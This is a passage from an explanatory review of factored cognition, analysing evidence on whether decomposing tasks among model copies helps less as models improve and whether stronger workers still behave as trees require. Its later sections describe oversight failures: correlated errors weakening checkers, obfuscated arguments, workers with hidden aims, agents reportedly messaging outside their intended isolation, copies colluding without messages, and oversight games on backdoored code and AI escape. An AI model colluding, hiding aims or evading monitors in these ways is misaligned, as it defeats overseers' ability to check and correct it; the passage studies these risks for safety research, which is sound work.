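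Researchers could address the argument about insight more directly by training a model only on text written before the invention of calculus and seeing whether a tree of its copies came up with the idea. Success would be striking if no later footnotes or misdated books had slipped into the training text. Failure would be hard to interpret, because so little text survives from before then that the model would probably reason badly anyway. Researchers also couldn't run a matching human tree, because participants today have grown up with ideas that are absent from the model's training text.

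Giving human and model workers the same reference works brings the humans' knowledge closer to the model's without trying to reduce what the model knows. The reference works should contain the facts but not the answer to the whole question, or either tree could look up that answer. The model could still recall it, and people benefit only if they realise what they need to check. Someone who has never heard that grapefruit juice can interact with medicines may not think to look it up. The model would also still read faster than people.

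Using invented facts and giving people and models the same handbook would remove most of the difference in their factual knowledge. The main remaining differences would be reading speed and familiarity with ways of splitting problems. But this would also remove much of what the person is in HCH to provide, such as knowledge of how people live and what they value. Comparing imaginary train fares doesn't require that knowledge, so people and models that agreed on every fare might still disagree about economic policy.

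## Does decomposition help less as models improve?

Decomposition probably helps less on a fixed task once a model can do most of it in a single call, but the gain may well return on harder tasks. The evidence for both claims is weaker than you would expect from the number of studies. Most studies compare different tasks or a few unrelated models, and ordinary features of measurement can make the gain appear to shrink even when the tree works as well as before.

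Most of the evidence comes from studies that compare one agent with a team of agents built from the same model. An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Teams aren't strict decomposition trees, because their members may debate, work in several rounds or change shared files, whereas a worker in HCH receives a question and returns an answer. But most teams divide up work and pass messages, so they can have the same handoff losses as a tree.

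### A crossover near 45%

The largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025), tested nine models on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations of model, benchmark and system. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and prompts and a matched token budget. In the first kind, a coordinator divided up the work and checked the results. In the second, the agents debated as equals. The third combined these two arrangements, and in the fourth the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs.

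The table gives averages over the models, with the best of the four kinds of team for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysing companies) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| Workbench (using office software) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information online) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 |
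| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 |

Kim and colleagues report changes from +80.8% to −70.0% relative to the single agent's score. The gain is the Finance Agent result in the table, and the loss comes from PlanCraft teams whose members worked separately and scored 17.0%.

Records of the runs show why the two tasks differ so much. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team split this work among three agents, one for the recipe, one for the inventory and one for the crafting, although only the crafting needed doing separately. In Finance Agent, different agents could read regulatory news, company filings and reports on operations, and a coordinator could then combine their findings.

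Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts a system's score from the model's general strength, the number of agents, the single agent's score on the task (the baseline) and other factors. Adding agents raised the predicted score when the baseline was below about 45% and lowered it when the baseline was above that. Their explanation is that a good single agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination still uses part of the budget.

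The figure of 45% is very uncertain. In the regression's standardised units, adding agents has an effect of 0.040 at an average baseline, and this effect falls by 0.236 for each standard deviation the baseline rises. The effect therefore reaches zero, the crossover, at 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the average baseline. But the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 were exact, that interval would allow a crossover anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

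It is also uncertain whether the effect of extra agents falls as the baseline rises. The simplest analysis of this interaction gives p = 0.004. But the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar, so they contain much less information than 260 independent results would. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this with cluster-robust standard errors, the interaction was no longer statistically significant, and they describe it as a directional pattern. They add that the correction is conservative with so few benchmarks, so the interaction may still exist.

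The effect that clearly survived the correction was that a higher baseline goes with a higher score. This only means that teams tend to do well where single agents do well, although Kim and colleagues treat it as confirmation that coordination helps less at high baselines. Another term gives better support for a decline, because kinds of team that spread errors more did relatively worse at high baselines. That term had p = 0.03 after the correction, but it was one of 19.

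Even a firm result about baselines wouldn't show whether decomposition helps less as models improve, because a baseline of 45% can come from a weak model on an easy task or a strong model on a hard one. Much of the contrast in the table is between tasks that divide naturally and tasks that don't, and using a team slightly improved results on Workbench despite a baseline of 63%.

Kim and colleagues found that the 45% rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which had also contributed to the regression. Yang and Shi point out that each combination had only 20 tasks and an uncertainty of about 20 points.

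According to Kim and colleagues, *Single-Agent or Multi-Agent Systems? Why Not Both?* (Gao et al., 2025) reports that the benefit of teams shrinks as the underlying models improve, and that the strongest models often do better alone.

### How a decline can appear by itself

Suppose two equally good models would each score 50% in a single call and 60% in a tree, given unlimited questions. On a test of 20 questions, one might by chance score 60% in a single call and the other 40%. If both score 60% in the tree, the model that looks stronger gains nothing and the one that looks weaker gains 20 points. The gain is the tree score minus the single-call score, so any error in the single-call score changes the gain by the same amount in the opposite direction.

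If every model has the same true gain and the errors are independent, a graph of gain against baseline has an expected slope of

−σₑ² / (σₛ² + σₑ²),

where σₛ² is the variance of the models' true baselines and σₑ² is the variance of the measurement errors. With 20 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the typical error is about 11 points. If the true baselines have a standard deviation of 20 points, the slope is −0.24. A model that scores ten points higher in a single call then appears to gain 2.4 points less from the tree.

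A similar problem may affect the regression by Kim and colleagues, although it predicts scores rather than gains. They describe the baseline as varying within each benchmark. If it is each model's own score, the baseline and the outcome are the same number in the 52 single-agent configurations, while noise weakens the link between them in the team configurations. The baseline would then appear to matter less when there are more agents, which is the pattern behind the 45% rule. Researchers can avoid this by measuring each model's strength on different questions from those used to calculate the gain.

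Ceiling effects can also make the gain fall, because a better model leaves fewer errors for the tree to remove. A tree that removes a quarter of the errors raises a score of 40% to 55%, a gain of 15 points, but raises a score of 80% only to 85%, a gain of 5. In general, if a single call scores S and the tree removes a fraction r of the errors, the gain is r(1 − S), which shrinks steadily as S rises even if r stays the same.

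The choice of scale matters here, since the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of 1.8 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Researchers should therefore choose a scale in advance. For supervision, the share of errors removed is often the most useful, because a person relying on the answers wants to know how many wrong ones remain. If decomposition removes a constant share of errors, its gain can become small but can't become a loss, so a clear reversal needs another explanation.

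Sometimes the tree itself limits how high scores can go. In *Decompose, Don't Expand*, Gowda (2026) gave nine models instructions for editing a three-dimensional scene. When an ordinary program took over some of the work, such as finding which objects to change, the smallest model's overall score rose from 27% to 85%, while the strongest model's rose from 89% to 90%.

The program's benefit also declined as a share of errors, since it removed about 80% of the smallest model's errors and 9% of the strongest one's. The program performed equally well with every model, so it helped strong models less. With it, all nine models scored 86% on choosing the right editing operation, although two had scored 100% without it. The test had only 88 cases, all from one kind of task, but the benefit should shrink in the same way in any tree where a component stays fixed while the model improves. If the new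 model replaces every worker, the tree can improve too.

### A test with model strength measured separately

Yang and Shi designed their customer-service experiment to test the 45% rule. Over the 12 combinations of model and subject area in their main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower than the single agent (95% interval: 12 to 44 points lower). In two combinations, the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict that a team would help, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent's score, while using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

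They measured each model's strength and its gain from working in a team on different subject areas, to avoid the artefact caused by a noisy baseline. The estimated slope was −0.41, so a model ten points stronger would gain about four points less from a team. But the 95% interval ran from −1.51 to +0.68, so the true figure could be anything from 15 points less to 7 points more. Results depended too much on how well each model suited the subject for the experiment to detect a trend.

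The team also had a serious handicap, because the agent that planned the work never saw the exact format that the database tools required. About three-quarters of its orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it. The 28-point loss is therefore good evidence that this team was worse than one agent, but much weaker evidence about how a well-designed team would do. It isn't reliable evidence about whether a well-designed team's gain would shrink as models improve.

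### Why the same message could help one model and hurt another

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, propose a reason why the gain might fall as models improve. When one worker hands over to another, the next worker has less to read, which helps if long texts confuse it. But the message may leave out something important. Yu and colleagues write the gain from a single handoff as

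G = H(M | m) − βΔ.

M is everything in the first worker's context, including instructions, tool results and its own reasoning, and m is the message that worker sends. H(M | m) is the amount of information in M that nobody could recover from m, so it measures how much context the handoff removes.

Δ is the handoff loss. If X is the next worker's subtask and Y is the result it should produce, then

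Δ = I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X),

where I(M; Y | X) is the information that M gives about Y to someone who already knows X. So Δ is the useful information that was in the first worker's context but didn't get into the message.

β is the weight given to useful information compared with the benefit of a shorter context. Yu and colleagues assume that it rises with model strength, because a stronger model is less distracted by irrelevant text and makes better use of details. Suppose a message removes 1,000 bits of context, five of which mattered. A weak model with β = 100 has a gain of 1,000 − 500 = 500, while a strong model with β = 300 has a loss of 500. The same message has helped one and hurt the other.

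Yu and colleagues derive the formula by choosing a measure of how good a message is and comparing a short message with one that passes on everything, so G is not measured in percentage points. The proof shows that the trade-off follows from that measure, but only experiments can show whether accuracy follows the same trade-off. If a message loses nothing (Δ = 0), β drops out, and the formula gives no reason to expect stronger models to gain less.

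To test the idea, Yu and colleagues compared a team with a single agent that followed the same subtasks in the same order but kept the whole context. This separates the effect of the handoff from that of splitting the task. They used three models and six measures of success from five benchmarks, giving 18 comparisons. The table shows the team's gains in points. The figures in brackets are its gains over a single agent that received no subtasks, a comparison closer to the tree gain.

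| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B (weakest) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: household tasks | +19.4 (0.0) | +15.7 (−1.5) | +2.3 (−6.0) |
| WideSearch: filling in tables from the web | +7.9 (+11.4) | +6.3 (+14.1) | +2.8 (+2.6) |
| TravelPlanner: common-sense checks | +1.1 (+1.1) | +18.3 (+10.0) | +2.8 (+4.4) |
| WebShop: buying a suitable product | +8.0 (+5.0) | +8.6 (−5.0) | −0.3 (+0.3) |
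| WorkBench: office software | −0.5 (−3.4) | −8.6 (−6.2) | −1.4 (−3.4) |
| TravelPlanner: budget and other firm limits | +1.7 (+1.7) | +16.1 (+11.6) | −23.3 (−17.7) |

Yu and colleagues expected little handoff loss in the first three rows and more in the last three. All nine gains in the first three rows are positive, as they predicted, compared with four of nine in the last three. The strongest model gained less than GPT-4o-mini in five of the six rows.

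Only the first two rows fall steadily from the weakest model to the strongest. The others rise and then fall, except WorkBench, which gets worse and then recovers. When the team is compared with an ordinary single agent, only the ALFWorld results fall steadily, and the team never beat the single agent there. The three models also come from different generations and two developers, so the columns differ in more than model strength.

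Yu and colleagues did not measure β in these experiments. They acknowledge that they use it as a qualitative stand-in for model strength, and that they judged the likely handoff loss from each task's structure. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a different β could explain almost any change in the gain.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the theory. They deliberately left useful facts out of the messages, which should hurt stronger models more if the theory is right. On ALFWorld, the two weaker models' scores each fell by 1.5 points and the strongest model's fell by 5.2. But on WebShop, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 7.8 points and the strongest model's by only 1.0.

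The biggest reversal in the table is also partly due to how the researchers divided the task. One traveller wanted a three-day trip from Oakland to Tucson for at most $1,400, but the workers who chose the transport, room, meals and attractions were never given the budget. Qwen3.5-27B stayed within the budget when it had all the information, while the team planned a trip costing $1,599. A worker that chose its own split could have added the budget to each subquestion in a few words, and a stronger model might be better at noticing that it should.

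A mistake can also become permanent when the next worker sees only the previous worker's conclusion. In one WorkBench task, the date was Thursday 30 November and somebody wanted a deadline of "next Friday", which should have meant 8 December. The first worker wrote "1 December" in its message. The second worker received neither the original phrase nor the current date, so it could not correct the error.

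### When a fresh start is worth a handoff

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes a similar trade-off using measurable quantities. In a chain of steps that must all succeed, a single agent's context grows with every step, which makes later steps more likely to fail. The paper calls this extra risk the attention tax. A new agent starts with a short context but may lack something that the summary left out, a risk the paper calls the handoff tax. Splitting the chain is better when the attention tax it avoids is greater than the handoff tax it adds.

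If a step fails with probability ε, they give it a penalty of −log(1 − ε), because these penalties can be added up over the chain. Their running example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction at a time, and they chose its numbers for illustration. A new agent fails on about 1% of transactions. If a single agent carries everything forward, its failure rate reaches 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Each handoff adds about the same penalty as a 2% chance of failure.

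If a new agent takes over after every transaction, these numbers give splitting a total advantage of

(L − 1)(0.001L − 0.0215)

for a ledger of L transactions. The advantage becomes positive at L = 22. A single agent should therefore check a ledger of 15 transactions, while a chain of agents should check one of 50.

If a stronger model loses accuracy only half as quickly as its context grows, the crossover moves from 22 transactions to 42. A single agent now does better than splitting on a ledger with 30 transactions. But if the stronger model also writes better summaries, halving the accuracy lost in handoffs, the crossover moves back to 22. Whether decomposition helps less as models improve therefore depends on whether long-context accuracy or summarising improves faster. If longer contexts didn't reduce accuracy at all, splitting would never win in this calculation, however long the chain.

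In a test on a ledger task, Anchan and Sen measured the attention tax from single-agent runs, and the handoff tax by comparing runs that continued with runs that handed over at the same point. They then predicted from these measurements that teams of agents doing five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at ten steps. The teams did outperform it at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and their success rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions.

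This is a better forecast than a graph of gain against model strength, because it doesn't depend on a new model following the trend of the old ones. Someone could measure both taxes for a new model without first running a large tree. But Anchan and Sen tested only one model on this task and ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the crossover is untested.

### Weak workers may be unable to use a tree

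A tree can also gain more as models improve, because its workers need some skill to split questions, write clear messages and combine answers. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo et al., 2026) describes a system that operates Android phones by dividing each task among five model-run agents, with jobs such as planning, deciding on the next action and carrying it out. On 90 tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, the system succeeded 79.4% of the time when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a frontier Google model, made the main decisions.

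Removing only the decomposition lowered success by 26.1 points (95% interval 16.7 to 35.6), to 53.3%. So a strong model can still benefit a great deal from dividing the work. But most of the researchers had built the system they were testing at their own company, Minitap, and the comparison didn't hold computation equal. In a related test, the full system typically took 281 seconds per task, versus 137 for a basic single agent.

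Favreau and colleagues' full system succeeded only 10.0% of the time when cheaper models filled every role. They didn't measure how much decomposition helped these weaker models, but the gain can't have been more than ten percentage points, because a single agent can't score below zero. On these tasks, then, the stronger model gained more from decomposition.

GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder differed in a similar way in the experiments with recursive language models, where Qwen3-Coder's code for managing deeper trees often contained errors. Yang and Shi also cite 2026 work that found that small models fail to collaborate below a minimum level of ability.

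How well a task is split may matter as much as how strong the worker is. Anchan and Sen cite a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) in which an expert-designed decomposition raised GPT-5's score on a long-context task from 57.0 to 96.5. Automatically designed teams failed on the same task. Someone who tried only the automatic designs might have concluded that GPT-5 was too strong to benefit from decomposition.

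The gain from decomposition can rise and then fall. Suppose a task has a fixed number of steps that must all be right, and a model makes twice as many errors per step in a single call as in a tree. The table gives the calculated gain in points as the model improves.

| Error rate per step in the tree | Gain on an 8-step task | Gain on an 80-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.1 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 26.3 | 0.0 |
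| 5% | 23.3 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 12.9 | 16.0 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 24.9 |
| 0.5% | 3.8 | 22.2 |

With an error rate of 20%, even the tree usually fails on the shorter task. As the model improves, the tree begins to succeed while the single call still fails, so the gain from decomposition grows. The gain then shrinks as the single call begins to succeed too. The longer task follows the same pattern, but at lower error rates. As the error rate drops from 5% to 1%, the gain falls from 23 to 7 points on the shorter task and rises from 2 to 25 points on the longer one.

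Real tasks won't follow this table exactly, partly because the ratio between the two error rates may differ in a stronger model. But it shows how two studies could find opposite trends and both be right. The table also fits the TravelPlanner results, where the middle model gained most on both measures, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

### When several steps fit inside one call

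As models improve, a single call can handle steps that once needed separate workers. To answer "What is the capital of the country where the inventor of dynamite was born?", a tree might use separate workers to find who invented dynamite, which country he was born in, and what that country's capital is. A strong model can answer "Stockholm" in one call, with or without writing out the intermediate steps.

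Gowda's results before the program took over any work show how much this ability can differ between models. Some instructions required several edits to the same scene, and the model had to identify and correctly describe each edit in a single answer. The smallest model got none of these instructions right, the largest of the five small local models got 62% and the strongest model got 85%. These percentages are rough because there were only 13 such instructions, but a model that gets none right clearly has more to gain from help than one that gets most of them right.

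The earlier proof about Transformers and chains of lookups implies that a Transformer's design allows it to do several steps in what looks from the outside like one operation, if training finds suitable weights.

In defining which tasks need an agent, Kim and colleagues say they expect some tasks that now require repeated interaction, such as fixing software, to become solvable in one attempt as models improve. A benchmark built to need a tree may then stop needing one, and the gain from using a tree on it would disappear.

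Better models can also do more work in each leaf of a tree. If a future model reliably does ten of today's steps in a single call, a task that used to need 1,000 leaves may need only 100. The tree then has fewer handoffs, which should make it more accurate. The gain from decomposition on the old tasks may still vanish, but the same number of workers can attempt tasks ten times as long. This is optimistic, because longer tasks may also be harder to split.

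### What a decline would mean

A falling gain from decomposition would be good news for a task that people already know how to set, such as checking a ledger of 30 transactions, because one call could do the job at less cost than a tree. Researchers would then have no reason to build the tree for accuracy alone, and an experiment showing a large gain for an older model would no longer be a useful guide.

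The same result would be very weak evidence about harder tasks. As models improve, the gain from decomposition can fall on eight-step tasks while rising on 80-step tasks, so comparing models on a fixed benchmark tends to understate what trees could do for future models. A better comparison would give each model tasks it solves about half the time in a single call. The gain might still fall on those tasks, perhaps because nobody knows how to split hard problems, and that would be much more worrying for factored cognition.

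A decline in how much decomposition helps models wouldn't imply a decline for people either. Models may get better at using long contexts, but people with little time won't, so what Anchan and Sen call the attention tax stays high for them. A tree may therefore continue to help people long after it has stopped helping models, and the gain from a model-run tree could become a worse guide to the gain from a human tree with each generation of models.

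If the purpose of the tree is to let people check the work, it can be useful even when it is less accurate than a single call. Suppose a single call is right 90% of the time but gives an answer that nobody can check, while a tree is right 86% of the time and shows its steps. If reviewers can find and correct 29% of the tree's errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones, they raise its accuracy by about 4 points (29% of 14), which matches the single call. If they correct more than that, the tree with review is more accurate.

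However, keeping the work checkable may mean giving up more accuracy as models improve. If the tree is still right 86% of the time and a single call is right 98% of the time, reviewers would have to correct about 86% of the tree's errors just to match the single call. Developers would have a strong incentive to use the single call. Larger leaves would also give people less to check, since ten steps that used to appear as ten messages might become one answer. Designers could require smaller steps, but this would add handoffs, and the steps would help reviewers only if the model really used them to reach its answer.

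## Will stronger models still behave as the tree requires?

Each worker in a tree has to answer the question it receives. Different workers have to make different mistakes, or a second opinion is worth little. A worker that combines answers has to notice when one of them is bad.

Today's models meet these conditions fairly well, but partly because they are weak. A call that sees one short question and retains nothing afterwards can do little except answer it. Many of its mistakes are slips, such as an unbalanced bracket or a list read in reverse, which another call often won't repeat and a checker can often spot. As models improve, slips should become rarer, and more of the remaining mistakes will be ones the model makes every time. A stronger model can also make a wrong answer more convincing, and may infer from a short question what the whole tree is for. So a tree that passes its tests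 with today's models could behave differently with stronger ones.

### Mistakes that workers share

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, even if their mistakes are unrelated. A measure of shared errors should therefore count only the agreement beyond chance. An older measure called error consistency does this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

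κ is 0 if the mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict, and 1 if both models always fail on the same questions. If both have an error rate of e, it follows that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong with probability

e + κ(1 − e).

Suppose one model checks another by answering the question itself, and catches a mistake whenever its own answer is right. If both models have an error rate of 20% and κ = 0.2, the checker misses 36% of the mistakes. If better models have an error rate of 5% but κ rises to 0.6, the checker misses 62%. Wrong answers then get through on about 3% of questions instead of 7%, but checking contributes much less to that result.

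These values are invented, but Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that κ tends to rise with ability. Their version of κ also distinguishes between different wrong answers to the same question and accounts for the models' confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. In the more accurate groups, the models' mistakes overlapped more. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

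Copies of one model probably share more mistakes than models from different developers, and shared mistakes limit how much voting can help. Designers could mix models from several developers, but the trend suggests that mixing will help less as models improve. HCH can't do this because all its workers are the same person. Errors shared among workers could therefore affect both a future-model tree and HCH, but the errors would be different in each.

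Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Part of the overall pattern arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but similarity and score still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A combining worker may be lenient in the same way towards answers from its own copies.

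The study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, whereas workers in a tree write free text. It also couldn't show that similarity causes lenient judging, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its ability.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Sometimes a worker knows that an argument must be wrong but can't locate the mistake. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics. A debater with a wrong answer could often construct an argument whose fatal error the opponent couldn't find, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument obfuscated.

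They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know isn't prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to pass it off as prime picks a number X, then claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number.

Formal logic gives a debater a general way to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but the debater needn't know which. The debater then splits each in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so someone who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

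A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments as trees, and less than half of each tree took about 30 nodes. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater at the leaves, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

Amplification has a similar problem even if nobody lies. According to a reply in the comments on the post, the equivalent is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. A tree that uses such a decomposition and gets the wrong answer can look the same as a good tree until someone expands the whole tree. Researchers can read every message in a tree of two or three levels, so the trees they have run so far are a poor test of how often this would happen in a large one.

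Stronger models could make the problem worse. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation short enough for an AI system to judge may be far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge. In a milder version of this problem, an expert may be rightly confident because of long experience but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. As models rely more on concepts of their own, their real reasons may move further from anything in the tree.

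*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes new rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and argue that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give both claims a probability of 50%. The dishonest prover can't identify which estimate is too low, so on average it gains nothing by challenging one.

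Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a "stable" way to split the claim into subclaims it can settle. A split is stable if small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion's probability much. If a conclusion needs all 100 of its independent subclaims to be true, lowering each subclaim's probability from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's to about 37%, so the argument is unstable. If any 60 of the 100 would be enough, the same change makes almost no difference.

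The new rules reject unstable arguments even when they are correct, because the rules offer no way to tell correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. This makes the method safer but less useful. A large tree in which one wrong node spoils the answer, such as a tree for the million-move Tower of Hanoi, is unstable. For a task like that, designers would have to find a more robust decomposition or do without the guarantee.

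The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The preprint defined stability using each subclaim's probability given the others, while the corrected version uses each subclaim's probability on its own. The theorem still doesn't establish how many important questions have stable arguments.

One reader in an online discussion admired the proofs but didn't think they should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten recursive decomposition. In another discussion, someone working on the theory thought decomposition probably wouldn't scale indefinitely without major new ideas, but saw little sign yet of a practical problem for systems modestly more capable than people. These views are compatible, because an obstacle that appears only in large trees or with much stronger workers may not matter soon.

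### Workers with other aims

Christiano and colleagues assumed that training would produce a model whose copies aim only to answer the question. If a copy has another aim, it may give an answer that serves that aim and pass it up the tree. High accuracy on ordinary questions wouldn't rule this out, because such a copy could still answer honestly in nearly every test.

Designers also can't assume that workers will communicate only through the tree. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If workers can reach each other outside the tree, three matching answers may all come from one worker, and a checker may already have agreed to approve what it receives.

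Copies of one model might even coordinate without exchanging messages. If they draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, a copy that writes a misleading answer may correctly predict that the copy checking the answer will approve it.

In HCH, every worker is a copy of the person whose judgment the tree is meant to extend, so this problem doesn't arise in the same form. The copies can be mistaken or careless, but they have no hidden aims that the person doesn't have. A tree of future models could therefore closely resemble HCH in structure and still lack the property that makes HCH attractive for supervision.

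### Checking an answer or deferring to it

Good results from people working with a model can also be misleading. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for part of the improvement, which is that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They did best when they sent none. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer, and a replication with a stronger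 model had similar results. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

The pattern didn't appear on QuALITY, a test in which participants had five minutes to answer questions about stories too long to read in that time. Recchia and colleagues think this is because people rarely knew the answers to begin with.

A person who defers to a model can score higher than either would alone. Suppose the person knows half the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 62.5%, while the model gets 60% of the questions in each half right. If the person defers to the model on the unfamiliar half, without evaluating any arguments, together they score 50% + 30% = 80%.

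Now suppose the model improves to 90% and the questions become so hard that the person knows none of the answers. The pair scores 90%, the same as the model alone, because the person corrects nothing. An experiment with the earlier model would have shown a gain of 17.5 points over the better partner, but that gain would disappear when people most need oversight.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own. In a preliminary one, 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Showing people the model's arguments for both possible answers raised their accuracy to 73%, which wasn't significantly different from that of the model alone.

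In the main experiment, 106 people each judged 48 answers from GPT-4 about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 was right on 75% of them. After reading an answer, people spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, intended to help them check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it.

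Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation. The list of questions gave them limited help, since experts thought only 39% of the questions about GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Twenty minutes is close to the fifteen Ought gave each worker, so their job was roughly that of a person in a human tree deciding whether to accept an answer on an unfamiliar subject. But the questions had only two possible answers, the procedures were simple and the participants weren't experts. Recchia and colleagues say we can learn little from their results about more elaborate methods of oversight. They knew of no published test in which human judges using such a method had done better than judges who were simply given a leading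 model's argument for its own answer.

### Deliberate attempts to extrapolate

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They also listed two ways this setup could make results too optimistic.

Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they will have learned from so much human writing. A model trained on people's judgments might therefore reproduce their mistakes instead of using its own better knowledge. The strong models in the experiments had no comparable practice at imitating weak models. In a tree, a worker might similarly give the answer that the worker above expects.

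The other difference is that the strong models had probably already seen material like the test questions, such as simple science questions. A future model's most important knowledge may be something no person ever wrote down, which may be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues began to test this with images. They used an old image classifier to supervise a newer model that had never seen labels, and the newer model still did considerably better than its supervisor. They also suggested having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models to see whether the results were similar.

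In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with ability. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess, where a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. They compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences.

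The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the strongest model's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. The overseer may supervise that model directly or through a chain, in which it checks a slightly stronger model that then checks the next.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
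| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot programs with hidden harmful behaviour | Side being overseen | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseer | 9.4% |

The 51.7% success rate in debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, and the estimates fall further as the gap widens. However, Engels and colleagues ran only single games and calculated the results of longer chains from straight lines fitted to the ratings. The calculation treats the steps as independent, while real steps might share errors or catch each other's. The models also acted deceptively because a prompt told them to, and a model with aims of its own may behave differently.

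The slopes of those lines are more relevant than the success rates to a tree in which every worker improves together. Suppose each point of general ability adds a points to a model's rating as overseer and b points to its rating on the other side. If both sides improve by g points, the odds of successful oversight change by a factor of

10^((a − b)g/400).

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, an improvement of 400 points raises the chance of success from 50% to 76%, or lowers it to 24% if the slopes are reversed. If the overseer is a person who doesn't improve, only b, the other side's slope, matters.

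### Would better workers also check better?

Stronger models may follow instructions more closely, find more mistakes and combine answers more carefully. If these abilities grow faster than the problems above, results from today's trees will underestimate how well future trees perform.

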